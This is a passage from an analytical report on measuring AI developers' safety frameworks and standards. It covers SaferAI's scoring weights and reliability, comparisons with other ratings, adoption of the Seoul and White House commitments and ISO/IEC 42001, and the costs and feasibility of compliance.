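Stelling and colleagues give the four dimensions equal weight, and weight the criteria within each dimension by how important they think each one is. The equal weighting is also a judgment about importance. Someone who thinks good governance is what makes a company keep its promises would give governance more than a quarter of the weight, while someone who wants to know whether the promises would work if kept might leave it out.

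Leaving this dimension out changes the ranking. When all four dimensions are weighted equally, Anthropic is just ahead of OpenAI, at 34% and 33%. On the other three alone, OpenAI is ahead, at about 33% to Anthropic's about 29%, and G42 falls from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

The order changes if governance gets too little weight. Suppose governance has weight *g* and the other three dimensions share the rest equally. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 14 points on governance and trails by about 3.3 points on the average of the others, so it stays ahead as long as 14*g* > 3.3(1 − *g*), which means governance must count for more than about 19% of the total. By the same method, G42 keeps third place as long as governance counts for more than about 14%.

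The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. If SaferAI multiplied its dimension scores instead of averaging them, as Alaga and colleagues suggest for the parts of their own rubric, OpenAI would come first with the same scores and weights, because its scores vary less across dimensions than Anthropic's.

Still, the weights matter less than these examples suggest. OpenAI scores higher than nine of the other eleven developers on all four dimensions, so no weighting could put any of those nine above it. Anthropic can't fall below third either, so both companies stay in the top three under any weighting, and only extreme weights would put another company between them. If the other three dimensions split the remaining weight equally, G42 would pass OpenAI only if governance counted for more than about 81% of the total, and Meta would pass Anthropic only if risk analysis counted for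 more than about 76%.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is much less secure and also depends on a handful of individual marks. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's overall score. Three such changes in OpenAI's favour would put it first. Stelling and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree about whether a criterion is "partially" or "moderately" addressed.

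### Do the two assessments agree?

Five companies appear in both SaferAI's study and the framework domain of the institute's index.

| Developer | SaferAI overall score | Institute's framework grade, December 2025 | Institute's framework grade, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
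| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

SaferAI's order matches the order of the July grades, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 when they are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The calculation squares the difference between each company's two ranks and adds up the squares. Here two companies each differ by one place, so the sum is 2. With five companies, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9.

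With only five companies, a correlation this high can arise by chance. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, and five of these would give a correlation of at least 0.9 with a given ranking (the identical order and the four that swap one pair of neighbours). Two assessors who ranked the companies at random would therefore reach at least 0.9 about 4% of the time.

The July grades are also hard to compare with SaferAI's scores because the two cover different versions of Anthropic's framework. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2, from May 2025, while the institute's reviewers judged version 3, which replaced it in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute says SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026. The December grades are closer in time to SaferAI's scores but agree with them less. The rank correlation is only about 0.58, with ties averaged (three companies tied at C+ and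 two at D+).

But this lower number is also fragile, because so few companies are compared. If Meta and Google DeepMind, which are one percentage point apart in SaferAI's table, swapped places, the correlation with the December grades would rise to 0.87 and the correlation with the July grades to 1.

A larger sample would not solve a more basic problem. The institute took the structure and indicators of its framework domain from SaferAI, which also supplied the evidence behind its own scores. The institute's reviewers did all of its grading and were free to disagree with SaferAI. But because both groups used the same indicators, they could agree closely whether or not those indicators measured the right thing. The 0.9 is weak evidence of reliability and almost no evidence of convergent validity.

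METR's list of common elements is closer to an independent check, since it did not come from SaferAI and records only which of the same twelve frameworks contain each element. Counting how many of six of the elements each framework contains gives a crude score. The six are conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing, a stated frequency of evaluations, accountability arrangements and a policy for updates.

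| Elements present, out of six | Developers | SaferAI's scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | 34% to 18% |
| 5 | Amazon | 18% |
| 4 | Magic, Naver | 11% and 10% |
| 3 | xAI, NVIDIA | 16% each |
| 2 | Cohere | 8% |

The six frameworks with every element are the top six in SaferAI's table, and Cohere is last in both the count and the table. The rank correlation across twelve developers is about 0.86, so two organisations with different lists broadly agree on which frameworks are thin. The count is no help with more contested comparisons, such as Anthropic and Microsoft, which both have every element but are 16 points apart in SaferAI's table.

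The two measures might agree partly because both reflect document length, since longer documents tend to mention more of everything. Checking whether SaferAI's scores still track the count among frameworks of similar length would test this, but only weakly, because there are just twelve documents.

### Where the disagreements come from

AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave a very different picture of one pair of companies.

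| Assessment | Google DeepMind | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SaferAI | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | 20% | 5% |

Stelling and colleagues attribute this difference to what each assessment covers, and do not see the results as contradictory. AI Lab Watch covers many kinds of safety practice, including some that never appear in frameworks. SaferAI covers only framework commitments, on which Meta does comparatively well. Meta's framework describes threat scenarios and the causal steps that could lead to each catastrophe, and it scored 41% on risk modelling, the highest of the twelve. It also makes more detailed commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary".

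This is probably right about AI Lab Watch, but it can't fully explain the disagreement. In December 2025 the institute's reviewers graded the frameworks as a separate domain, using SaferAI's own indicators, and still gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+. Unless the reviewers had different versions of the documents, they must have read the same commitments differently or cared about different ones.

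Investors have a similar problem with ESG ratings, which are supposed to measure how well companies handle environmental, social and governance issues. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six agencies and found an average correlation of only 0.54. It attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, or how agencies judge the same issue, for instance by counting lawsuits from employees or by looking at staff turnover. Another 38% came from scope, or which issues an agency includes, such as whether it considers lobbying at all. The remaining 6% came from weight, or how much each issue counts towards the total.

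The three parts (scope, measurement and weight) describe the disagreements between AI ratings well. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch seem to disagree over Meta mostly because their ratings differ in scope. Whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranks higher depends on the weights. The disagreement between SaferAI and the institute's reviewers over Meta and Google DeepMind could come from measurement or weight. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the reviewers chose their own weights and the institute does not publish them.

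Each kind of disagreement calls for a different response. Disagreements over scope don't need to be resolved, because readers can choose the rating that covers what they care about. Readers can also settle disagreements over weight for themselves if the assessor publishes the separate scores, as SaferAI does. Disagreements over measurement are more serious, because if two competent people read the same paragraph about audits and one gives it 25% while the other gives it 75%, at least one of them is wrong, and no choice of weights will fix that. The proportions for AI frameworks may differ from those for ESG, but the ESG result is a reason not to spend most of the effort arguing about weights.

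Berg and his co-authors also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that liked a company overall tended to score it higher on individual issues. SaferAI's study could have the same problem, because one researcher gave every company its initial scores on three dimensions. If that researcher's general impression of each company influenced the scores, they should correlate more strongly with each other than with the governance scores, which someone else initially assigned.

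Across the twelve developers, the three dimensions that one person scored correlate slightly more with each other (0.67 on average) than with governance (0.53). However, most of the difference comes from a very high correlation (0.91) between risk identification and risk analysis, which cover closely related matters. Risk treatment correlates more with governance (0.75) than with risk identification or risk analysis. The figures therefore don't suggest a strong rater effect, although twelve companies are too few to rule one out, and the two reviewers may have reduced any effect there was.

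### Measuring reliability properly

SaferAI describes a careful scoring process but reports no statistic for how much the scorers agreed. Two more researchers reviewed the initial scores, but they saw them before forming their own view, so their review can't show whether they would have agreed independently. A reviewer who might have chosen 50% alone may well accept a colleague's 25% if it comes with a plausible reason. Revising until disagreements are minimal probably improves the final scores, but it also removes the evidence of how much the researchers initially disagreed.

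Blind double scoring would supply that evidence. Two people would score the same frameworks without seeing each other's marks, and SaferAI would publish the level of agreement before anyone discussed the differences. They could score a random sample of 150 items instead of repeating all 780. If they agreed exactly on about 70% of the sample, the rate across all 780 would probably be within about 7 percentage points of that.

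The agreement rate should be corrected for chance. Most frameworks score poorly on most criteria, so two assessors can agree often without reading closely. If each gave a low mark at random 70% of the time, both would give a low mark on 49% of the criteria and a higher one on 9%, so they would agree on 58%. Krippendorff's alpha, which Madhavan and colleagues used for their list of concerns, makes this kind of correction.

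Knowing the typical disagreement on one criterion would also help show which gaps between companies are real. Suppose all 65 criteria count equally and a scorer's errors on them are independent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Averaging would cancel most of the error, leaving a standard deviation of about 1.9 points in each overall score and about 2.6 points in the difference between two companies. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI could then easily be noise, but its 14-point lead over Google DeepMind would be very unlikely to be. The errors are probably not fully independent, though. If a scorer distrusts a company and marks it 5 points too low on every criterion, averaging removes none of that error.

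The Future of Life Institute could do something similar by publishing how many reviewers graded each domain and how widely their grades varied, which would preserve the reviewers' confidentiality. If five reviewers' grades for a company had a standard deviation of 0.5, their average would have a standard error of about 0.22. The 0.3-point gap between Google DeepMind's C and Meta's C− in July would then be hard to distinguish from chance. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their own weights and keeping grades consistent, and the spread would show how inconsistent the grades are.

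Readers also can't use successive editions of the index to check whether the panel would give the same document the same grade twice, because the companies keep changing their frameworks. Between December and July, the grade for Anthropic's framework rose from C+ to B−, even though the institute criticised the new version for weakening its position on when the company would pause. The rest of the document may have improved, or the reviewers may have been more lenient. The institute could find out by slipping an old framework into the next round and comparing the two grades.

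Testing convergent validity requires assessors who start from a different idea of quality. Stelling and colleagues expect frameworks that score high on their 65 criteria to also do well on broader rubrics, such as the one by Alaga and colleagues. Graders who had never seen SaferAI's scores or notes could test this by applying that rubric to the same twelve documents. They would need access to the companies to judge criteria that can't be assessed from a published text, such as whether safety staff have enough time and authority. The two assessments are also most likely to differ on these criteria.

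## What does wide adoption show?

Scoring a framework takes experts a lot of work. Counting the organisations that have adopted one seems to take less, but the count can include three kinds of adoption. A company can publicly sign commitments that someone else wrote, publish a framework of its own, or have an outside auditor certify that it meets a standard. It can do any of these without complying, and checking compliance takes much more work because someone has to examine what the company actually did.

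### Counting certificates, signatures and influence

Private certification bodies, not ISO, issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, as the think tank CEPA explains, and accreditation bodies check some of these certifiers. ISO's annual survey of certificates is the first place to look for a reliable count. The latest edition covers valid accredited certificates as of 31 December 2025, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), a notice from the accreditation bodies' international association. That leaves out certificates from unaccredited certifiers, and there may be quite a few of these. The certifier BSI warns of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers in a press release carried by ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification*, although BSI is accredited and gains from the warning.

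NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) reports roughly 350 certified organisations by mid-2026. NovelVista sells training for the standard and attributes the number to unnamed "industry compilations", so it is a rough guide at best.

Counts of certificates can also rise solely because reporting changes. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) runs CertSearch, a database of accredited certificates for all kinds of management systems. IAF (2025) reports that after it published new rules on uploading in October 2023, certifiers added more than 1.4 million certificates during a 12-month transition, bringing the total to over 2.55 million. The database more than doubled, probably mostly because it captured more of the certificates that already existed.

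A certificate also doesn't always correspond to one organisation. Emirates 24/7's *DIFC becomes first financial centre to achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance* says that the certificate of Dubai's financial centre covers an "ecosystem" of more than 10,000 registered companies. An auditor probably didn't examine how each company manages AI. AWS, Google and Microsoft hold certificates that cover only parts of their AI operations, according to CEPA's article.

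Organisations don't sign the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and it has no official certificate comparable to the ISO one, so estimates of its use come from surveys. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 33% of respondents named it as an influence on their responsible AI practices, and 36% named ISO/IEC 42001. Both were new entries in 2025, so the survey can't yet show a trend. Organisations can also be influenced by a document without following it. In BSI's own research, 26% of business leaders said their organisation was taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. If NovelVista's figure is about right, and only 10,000 organisations in the world use AI seriously, 3.5% of them have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

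When the European Commission first published the list of signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, in August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign at all. The safety and security chapter contains the Code's strictest requirements, but it applies only to developers of the most capable models. Many of the 26 were small companies with no such model, so accepting that chapter didn't require them to do anything.

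### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later, according to METR. By December 2025, twelve had published one. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two of the 20 signatories, IBM and Samsung, both signed at Seoul but appear on neither list.

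The share of companies with a framework depends on which companies are included in the total. Alibaba and DeepSeek build frontier models but did not sign the commitments or publish a framework.

| Companies in the denominator | Number | Share with a published framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The signatories that Stelling and colleagues name | 18 | 67% |
| All signatories | 20 | 60% |
| All signatories, plus Alibaba and DeepSeek | 22 | 55% |
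| The same, plus five more developers without a framework | 27 | 44% |

The 60% figure is the right one for judging whether companies kept their word, because it excludes Alibaba and DeepSeek, which made no such promise. Both belong in the count when measuring how much of the industry has a framework, but that share depends on which companies qualify as frontier developers, and there is no agreed list. The last row shows how much adding five companies would change the share. Five of the nine companies (56%) in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index had a framework. Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had none more than two years after the Seoul summit.

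All of these percentages count Naver and OpenAI equally. Giving more weight to the developers with the most capable models would better measure how much of the danger the frameworks cover. This would probably raise the share, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks.

Those three companies had also published their first frameworks before the summit, Google DeepMind by only a few days. The Seoul summit can therefore explain at most nine of the twelve. Nine of the 17 signatories (53%) that had no framework when the summit opened later published one, and some might have done so anyway.

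The count also doesn't reflect what the frameworks contain, and SaferAI's scores for them vary widely. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all still count as having a framework, although the Future of Life Institute reports that all four have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach a red line.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded fifteen companies to accept eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find flaws, to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can and can't do.

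Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the sixteen companies had kept their commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording, and gave a company a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks and press reports did not count.

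Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. SaferAI's study has no comparable figure. But chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. They blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had had only five months since signing. The weakest area was the security of model weights. The paper gives two averages for it, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, but only the lower one fits the individual scores. Eleven companies got none of the three available points, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two each, and the other two got at most one each. The total is therefore at most 8 of 48 points, or 17%.

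A score of 17% does not show that companies leave their weights unprotected. Public reporting is one of the eight commitments, but the companies never promised to publish how they meet the other seven, and they may have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. Secrecy is harder to justify for another low-scoring item, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, because outsiders have to know about a reward to be attracted by it. Eight companies scored zero on that item.

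Some of the scores are too generous. Eight companies got all four points for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they make no models that produce either. Without those 32 points, the companies would have met 224 of 448 indicators, or 50%. All sixteen got a point for joining a forum where companies share information because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only seven got the point for a forum that shares information about risks. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% could therefore be higher or lower than the true rate of compliance.

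It also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies like to advertise what their products can do and would surely have done this without a promise to the president. Measuring the effect of signing would require knowing what the signatories did beforehand, or comparing them with similar companies that did not sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that future commitments require each company to publish a report after about six months on what it has done to meet them.

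President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but this did not cancel the companies' commitments, which by their terms last until regulation on the same issues comes into force. It is now unclear whether they still apply, since laws like SB 53 cover only some of those issues. This uncertainty may not matter much, because the White House never set up a way to monitor whether companies kept the commitments.

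### How adoption can mislead

Suppose half of all developers manage risk carefully. How much an observer learns from a signature depends on how much more likely these developers are to sign than the rest. The table shows the results for four hypothetical documents.

| Document | Careful developers that adopt it | Careless developers that adopt it | Overall adoption | Chance that an adopter is careful |
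| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demanding | 60% | 10% | 35% | 86% |
| Easy to sign | 90% | 80% | 85% | 53% |
| Required by law | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Useful as cover | 40% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

The demanding document has the lowest adoption, but a developer that adopts it is very likely to be careful. More than twice as many developers adopt the easy document, and adopting it is almost no evidence that a developer is careful.

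Vague documents are easy to sign. One of the White House commitments was to work on "advancing privacy", and it is hard to imagine a company refusing. Wang and colleagues question whether commitments this general mean anything. A document that specified the privacy measures a company must take would probably have attracted fewer signatures but been more useful.

Companies may also have little choice. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, so a new framework from one of them may show only that the company is complying with the law. Customers can also create pressure. According to CEPA's article, ISO/IEC 42001 certificates appeal to nervous corporate buyers, and a supplier that fears losing a contract will want one whether or not it cares about safety. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* describes a survey with 861 responses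 on standards of all kinds, in which quality and safety were the main reasons for adopting them. Regulation and supplier requirements also played a part, and respondents may have overstated their concern for quality and safety because a standards organisation was asking.

Once every company has to adopt a document, adoption no longer helps an outsider tell companies apart. The requirement can still make companies safer if the document is good and somebody enforces it. Enforcement matters because employers do not always follow even a legal requirement, as New York City's law on auditing hiring software shows.

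Most worryingly, careless companies may be keener to sign than careful ones, because they have more to gain from looking respectable. Economists call this adverse selection, and the chemical industry provides a well-known example. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US industry's trade association responded with the Responsible Care programme, which committed its members to codes of practice on health, safety and the environment. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

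*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that US plants report to the government. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members, so a customer who took membership as a sign of a cleaner company would, on average, have been wrong. Members also improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began.

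The comparison with AI has limits. The trade association required all its members to take part in Responsible Care, so some companies may have joined for the association's lobbying or contacts rather than for the programme. The programme also may not have caused members' slower improvement. However, the lack of penalties is very similar. At least six companies signed the Seoul commitments but did not publish a framework, and they have faced only some criticism for it.

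The White House scores appear to show the opposite of adverse selection. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices were already closer to the commitments. But they could score only what companies chose to publish, whereas King and Lenox had pollution data. A large company that wants to look respectable has the resources to publish a lot, and a heavily polluting chemical company with a good communications department might also have scored well on a similar rubric. Nobody has the equivalent of emissions data for AI developers, so it is unclear whether careless developers are more likely to sign.

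### Why adoption still matters

Despite these problems, adoption matters because a standard reduces risk only if developers use it. If twenty developers each create the same amount of risk, a strict standard that halves a developer's risk but that only two adopt reduces the total by 5%. A modest standard that cuts a developer's risk by 10% and that all twenty adopt reduces the total by 10%. However, which developers adopt a standard can matter more than how many do. If the two that adopt the strict standard created 60% of the total risk, it would cut the total by 30%.

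Wide adoption also lets researchers compare companies. Wang and colleagues could rate sixteen companies on one scale only because all had accepted the same eight commitments. Stelling and colleagues argue that comparison also shows what is feasible. When one developer publishes detailed thresholds or brings in outside auditors, its competitors have a harder time claiming that this is impractical.

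A standard with many users can also support a profession of auditors, because there is enough work to justify training them. In 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

Adoption is most informative about a company when the requirement is demanding and voluntary. All sixteen companies signed the White House commitments, which included protecting model weights against insiders, but only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to detect insider threats.

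## How hard is a standard to put into practice?

A company may fail to meet a requirement because it doesn't want to or because it can't, and counting adopters doesn't distinguish the two. The rubric by Alaga and colleagues covers this with a feasibility criterion, but a single grade combines obstacles with very different remedies. A grant could help a firm that lacks money, but if there is no way to measure a risk, someone has to invent one. The table splits the difficulty into five parts that an assessor could measure separately.

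| Part of the difficulty | Possible measure |
| --- | --- |
| Money | Extra spending in the first year and in each later year |
| Staff time | Extra hours of work, by role |
| Scarce expertise | Number of qualified people, and how long a company waits for one |
| Access to information | Share of the required facts that the company can obtain |
| Science | Whether several competent teams using the same method get the same answer |

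### Money

The AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software that decides who gets a place at a university, to have a quality management system. This is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. In late 2020, the think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated the cost of such a system on behalf of the European Commission. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) puts the estimate at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a new system, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it.

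CEPS published the article because another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, had used CEPS's study to claim that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. The Center reached that figure by applying a compliance cost of 17% to all spending on AI. CEPS objected that the main duties would cover only about 10% of AI systems, and that the 17% figure was for a company that met none of the requirements already. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left quality management out of their own estimate because most companies that make AI systems already have it.

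The cost therefore depends heavily on what procedures a company already has. A maker of medical devices may only need to extend its existing ones, while a start-up could pay the full amount. CEPS also made its estimate before there was a detailed standard for such a system. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced in July 2026 that this standard, BS EN 18286, had been published. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece critical of the Act, gives higher figures for a company with 50 workers, at €320,000 to €600,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards.

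The same kind of work costs very little relative to the investment in the largest models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what developers would pay under a strict draft of the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The nonprofit was arguing for strict rules at the time.

| Cost per model | Trained with 10^24 operations | Trained with 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
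| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluations | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Published share of total investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The larger model costs about 33 times as much to build as the smaller one, but complying costs only 1.7 times as much. The estimates of compliance cost as a share of investment are somewhat too low because the investment includes the full price of the computer chips, which a developer can reuse. If four models used the same hardware, the larger model's share would still be only about 0.26%, up from 0.07%.

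A more serious omission is the cost of acting on the results. If an evaluation shows that a model is dangerous, the developer may have to delay the release for months and lose customers to a competitor. Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally, which it dropped in February 2026, could have cost it far more than any evaluation.

Cost estimates for ISO/IEC 42001 certification come mostly from companies that sell help with it, and they vary widely. Elevate Consult's *ISO 42001 Certification vs Compliance* puts the cost in 2026 at $85,000 for small teams and up to $650,000 for large enterprises. ISO Docs' *ISO 42001 Certification Cost* says a mid-sized organisation will probably pay 10,000 to 20,000, presumably in dollars. But it also lists ranges for four separate cost factors, and if these are meant to be added together, their lower ends total $25,000. Neither estimate is reliable enough for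 setting a budget, let alone for comparing standards.

### Staff time

Elevate Consult says a 50-person company should expect to spend 200 to 400 hours of its own staff's time on ISO/IEC 42001, or five to ten weeks of work for one person. This estimate also comes from a seller.

Companies that already run other management systems should need less time. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the logistics company TVS SCS UK applied ISO/IEC 42001 while building an AI assistant for its staff. The company first mapped the new requirements onto systems it already ran for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and the environment. It could then reuse existing processes, such as those for data management and cybersecurity. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) claims that an organisation can build on such systems with "minimal effort". This is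 plausible for the paperwork, but a company that has never tested an AI model will need a new procedure for testing one.

The certifier's time also costs money. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, bases the length of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit on the number of staff who work on the AI life cycle, then adjusts it for factors such as the AI system's complexity. A bank with 10,000 employees and a small AI team might therefore need a shorter audit than an AI company with 500 employees.

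A useful study would record the hours that 20 or 30 organisations spent implementing a standard, along with their size and existing systems. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework would be harder to study this way because its outcomes are so open-ended that one company could finish in a week and another could spend years on them.

### Help for smaller firms

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it burdens small firms most. Setting up a quality management system for €330,000 would take 16.5% of the annual revenue of a company that earns €2 million, but the same amount is only 0.07% of the €457 million that the Future Society estimates GPT-4 required.

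*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew lessons for AI from workshops on standards in five other fields. It notes that BSI charged about $280 an hour to audit quality management for medical devices and $480 an hour to review technical documents. Even reading a standard can cost hundreds of dollars, because the organisation that wrote it often owns the copyright. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that professional bodies set up funds to buy access for smaller firms.

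Narayanan and colleagues recommend that Congress create an office in the Department of Commerce to help companies comply with AI standards. Their main model is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces workplace safety rules. OSHA separates the staff who advise companies from the inspectors who fine them. Under a related programme, state governments send consultants to smaller businesses for free. The consultants don't report violations to the inspectors, and OSHA suspends inspections until the business has corrected the problems.

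Separating advice from enforcement matters because a small firm is unlikely to ask for help if the adviser might fine it. However, as evidence for OSHA's outreach, Narayanan and colleagues cite only the more than 6,200 activities its advisers carried out in 2022, affecting 2.7 million people, and not how many injuries they prevented. An AI version of this service would also need deadlines, or a firm could keep its case open to avoid inspection.

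Another way to help small firms is to require less of them. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains that the Commission's package of amendments extends simplified quality management from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones. This lowers costs but could also reduce safety, since a small company can sell a dangerous product. Clearer guidance on how to apply the rules does not have this drawback. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) says that businesses and others have repeatedly asked for such clarity, often more than for changes to the rules.

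### Expertise and information

Salaries give a rough idea of which skills are scarce. The Future Society assumed €424,906 a year for a researcher who attacks models to find dangerous behaviour, based on the highest-paid job posting it found, and €200,000 for operations and legal staff. But salaries don't show whether a company can hire anyone. If a standard requires a test that only three teams in the world can carry out, and each team can test eight models a year, at most 24 models a year can meet the requirement, however much their developers pay.

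People with the right skills may also lack tools. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and catalogued 390 auditing tools. Many of the tools help evaluate a system, but only 45 help auditors discover harms or decide what to investigate. The auditors often adapted existing tools or built their own.

Some requirements fail because nobody recorded the necessary information. The makers of the AI Bill of Materials (AIBOM), a standard format for listing the datasets and models in an AI system, had this problem. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 contributors developed the format as an extension of SPDX, an existing standard for listing software components.

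Early drafts of the standard were meant to capture every detail, and practitioners consistently objected because most organisations don't keep such detailed records. A full list for a self-driving car could take up several gigabytes. Even for ImageNet, one of the best-known image datasets, the sources of the data aren't fully disclosed. The group considered 103 fields and kept 36 by the paper's headline count, but the counts for the standard's two parts add up to 38. Only 11 are compulsory, five for models and six for datasets.

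Rajbahadur and colleagues conclude that standards in fast-moving fields should put adoption before completeness. They point out that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face lack a complete model card, which has many fields to fill in. When a large software company tried the AIBOM, automatic tools could fill in 40% of the fields for models made by others. The share of fields filled in is a good measure of access to information, and other standards bodies could ask a few companies to fill in a draft before the standard is finalised.

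Shorter standards can leave out important information, though. The group decided not to list every possible form of bias and created a single field for known biases. A developer that has never tested for bias has none to report, so its entry could look better than a competitor's that tested thoroughly and found three problems. A second field listing the tests the developer ran would fix most of this with little extra work.

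### The peer ceiling

The hardest part to measure is whether the necessary science exists. One approach is to check whether any developer has already committed to a practice. For each of their 65 criteria, Stelling and colleagues take the highest mark that any of the twelve developers earned, then combine these marks into one score, the peer ceiling. For example, Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated risk officer, 10% on having an advisory committee and 75% on external audits, while OpenAI scored 0%, 90% and 50%. A developer that copied Anthropic's risk officer, OpenAI's committee and G42's audits would score 75%, 90% and 90%.

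Across all the criteria, the peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median score of 18%. The gap varies a lot between dimensions.

| Dimension | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance gap is a problem of adoption, since AI developers could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks, airlines and nuclear plants have had for decades. The problem in risk analysis may instead be innovation, because nobody has yet invented good enough methods. The study's scores for risk treatment fit this explanation. The peer ceiling is 74% for securing models against theft, where developers can borrow from cybersecurity, but only 40% for safeguards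 against misuse.

A low top score can also mean that developers don't want to make a commitment. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, yet a developer can write down a maximum acceptable risk without any new science, which is needed only to show that the risk stays below that maximum. Scores for searching for unknown kinds of risk were near zero, but an earlier version of OpenAI's framework promised a dedicated team effort to do this, so the low scores don't prove that such a commitment is impossible.

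A high maximum score on a criterion can also be misleading, because it shows only that a company was willing to write something down. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from outside the five companies that Stelling and colleagues consider the leading developers. They caution that a company under little pressure to carry out its promises can easily publish ambitious ones. For example, G42's promise of annual external audits would be much better evidence that such audits are feasible if G42 published the results of one. Stelling and colleagues also don't know whether a practice that works at one company would work at another.

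Taking the highest of twelve marks also exaggerates the gap. Suppose all twelve frameworks were equally good and the scorers' errors were independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The highest mark on each criterion would still be about 24 points above the true mark on average. The actual overall gap between the peer ceiling and the median is 36 points. The real errors may be smaller, since several researchers reviewed the marks, but some of the gap is probably noise.

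The peer ceiling is therefore most useful for choosing which practices to investigate. Each investigation would start by checking whether the developer that promised the practice has kept to it.

### Difficulty and quality

None of these measures shows whether a standard is good, because easy and hard requirements can both be useful or useless. A requirement to name one person who can stop a release is easy to meet and could prevent a disaster, while a requirement to "support responsible innovation" is even easier and does nothing. Having outside experts attack a model's safeguards is hard because the work is difficult, but recording every decision in three incompatible formats is hard because someone wrote the rule badly.

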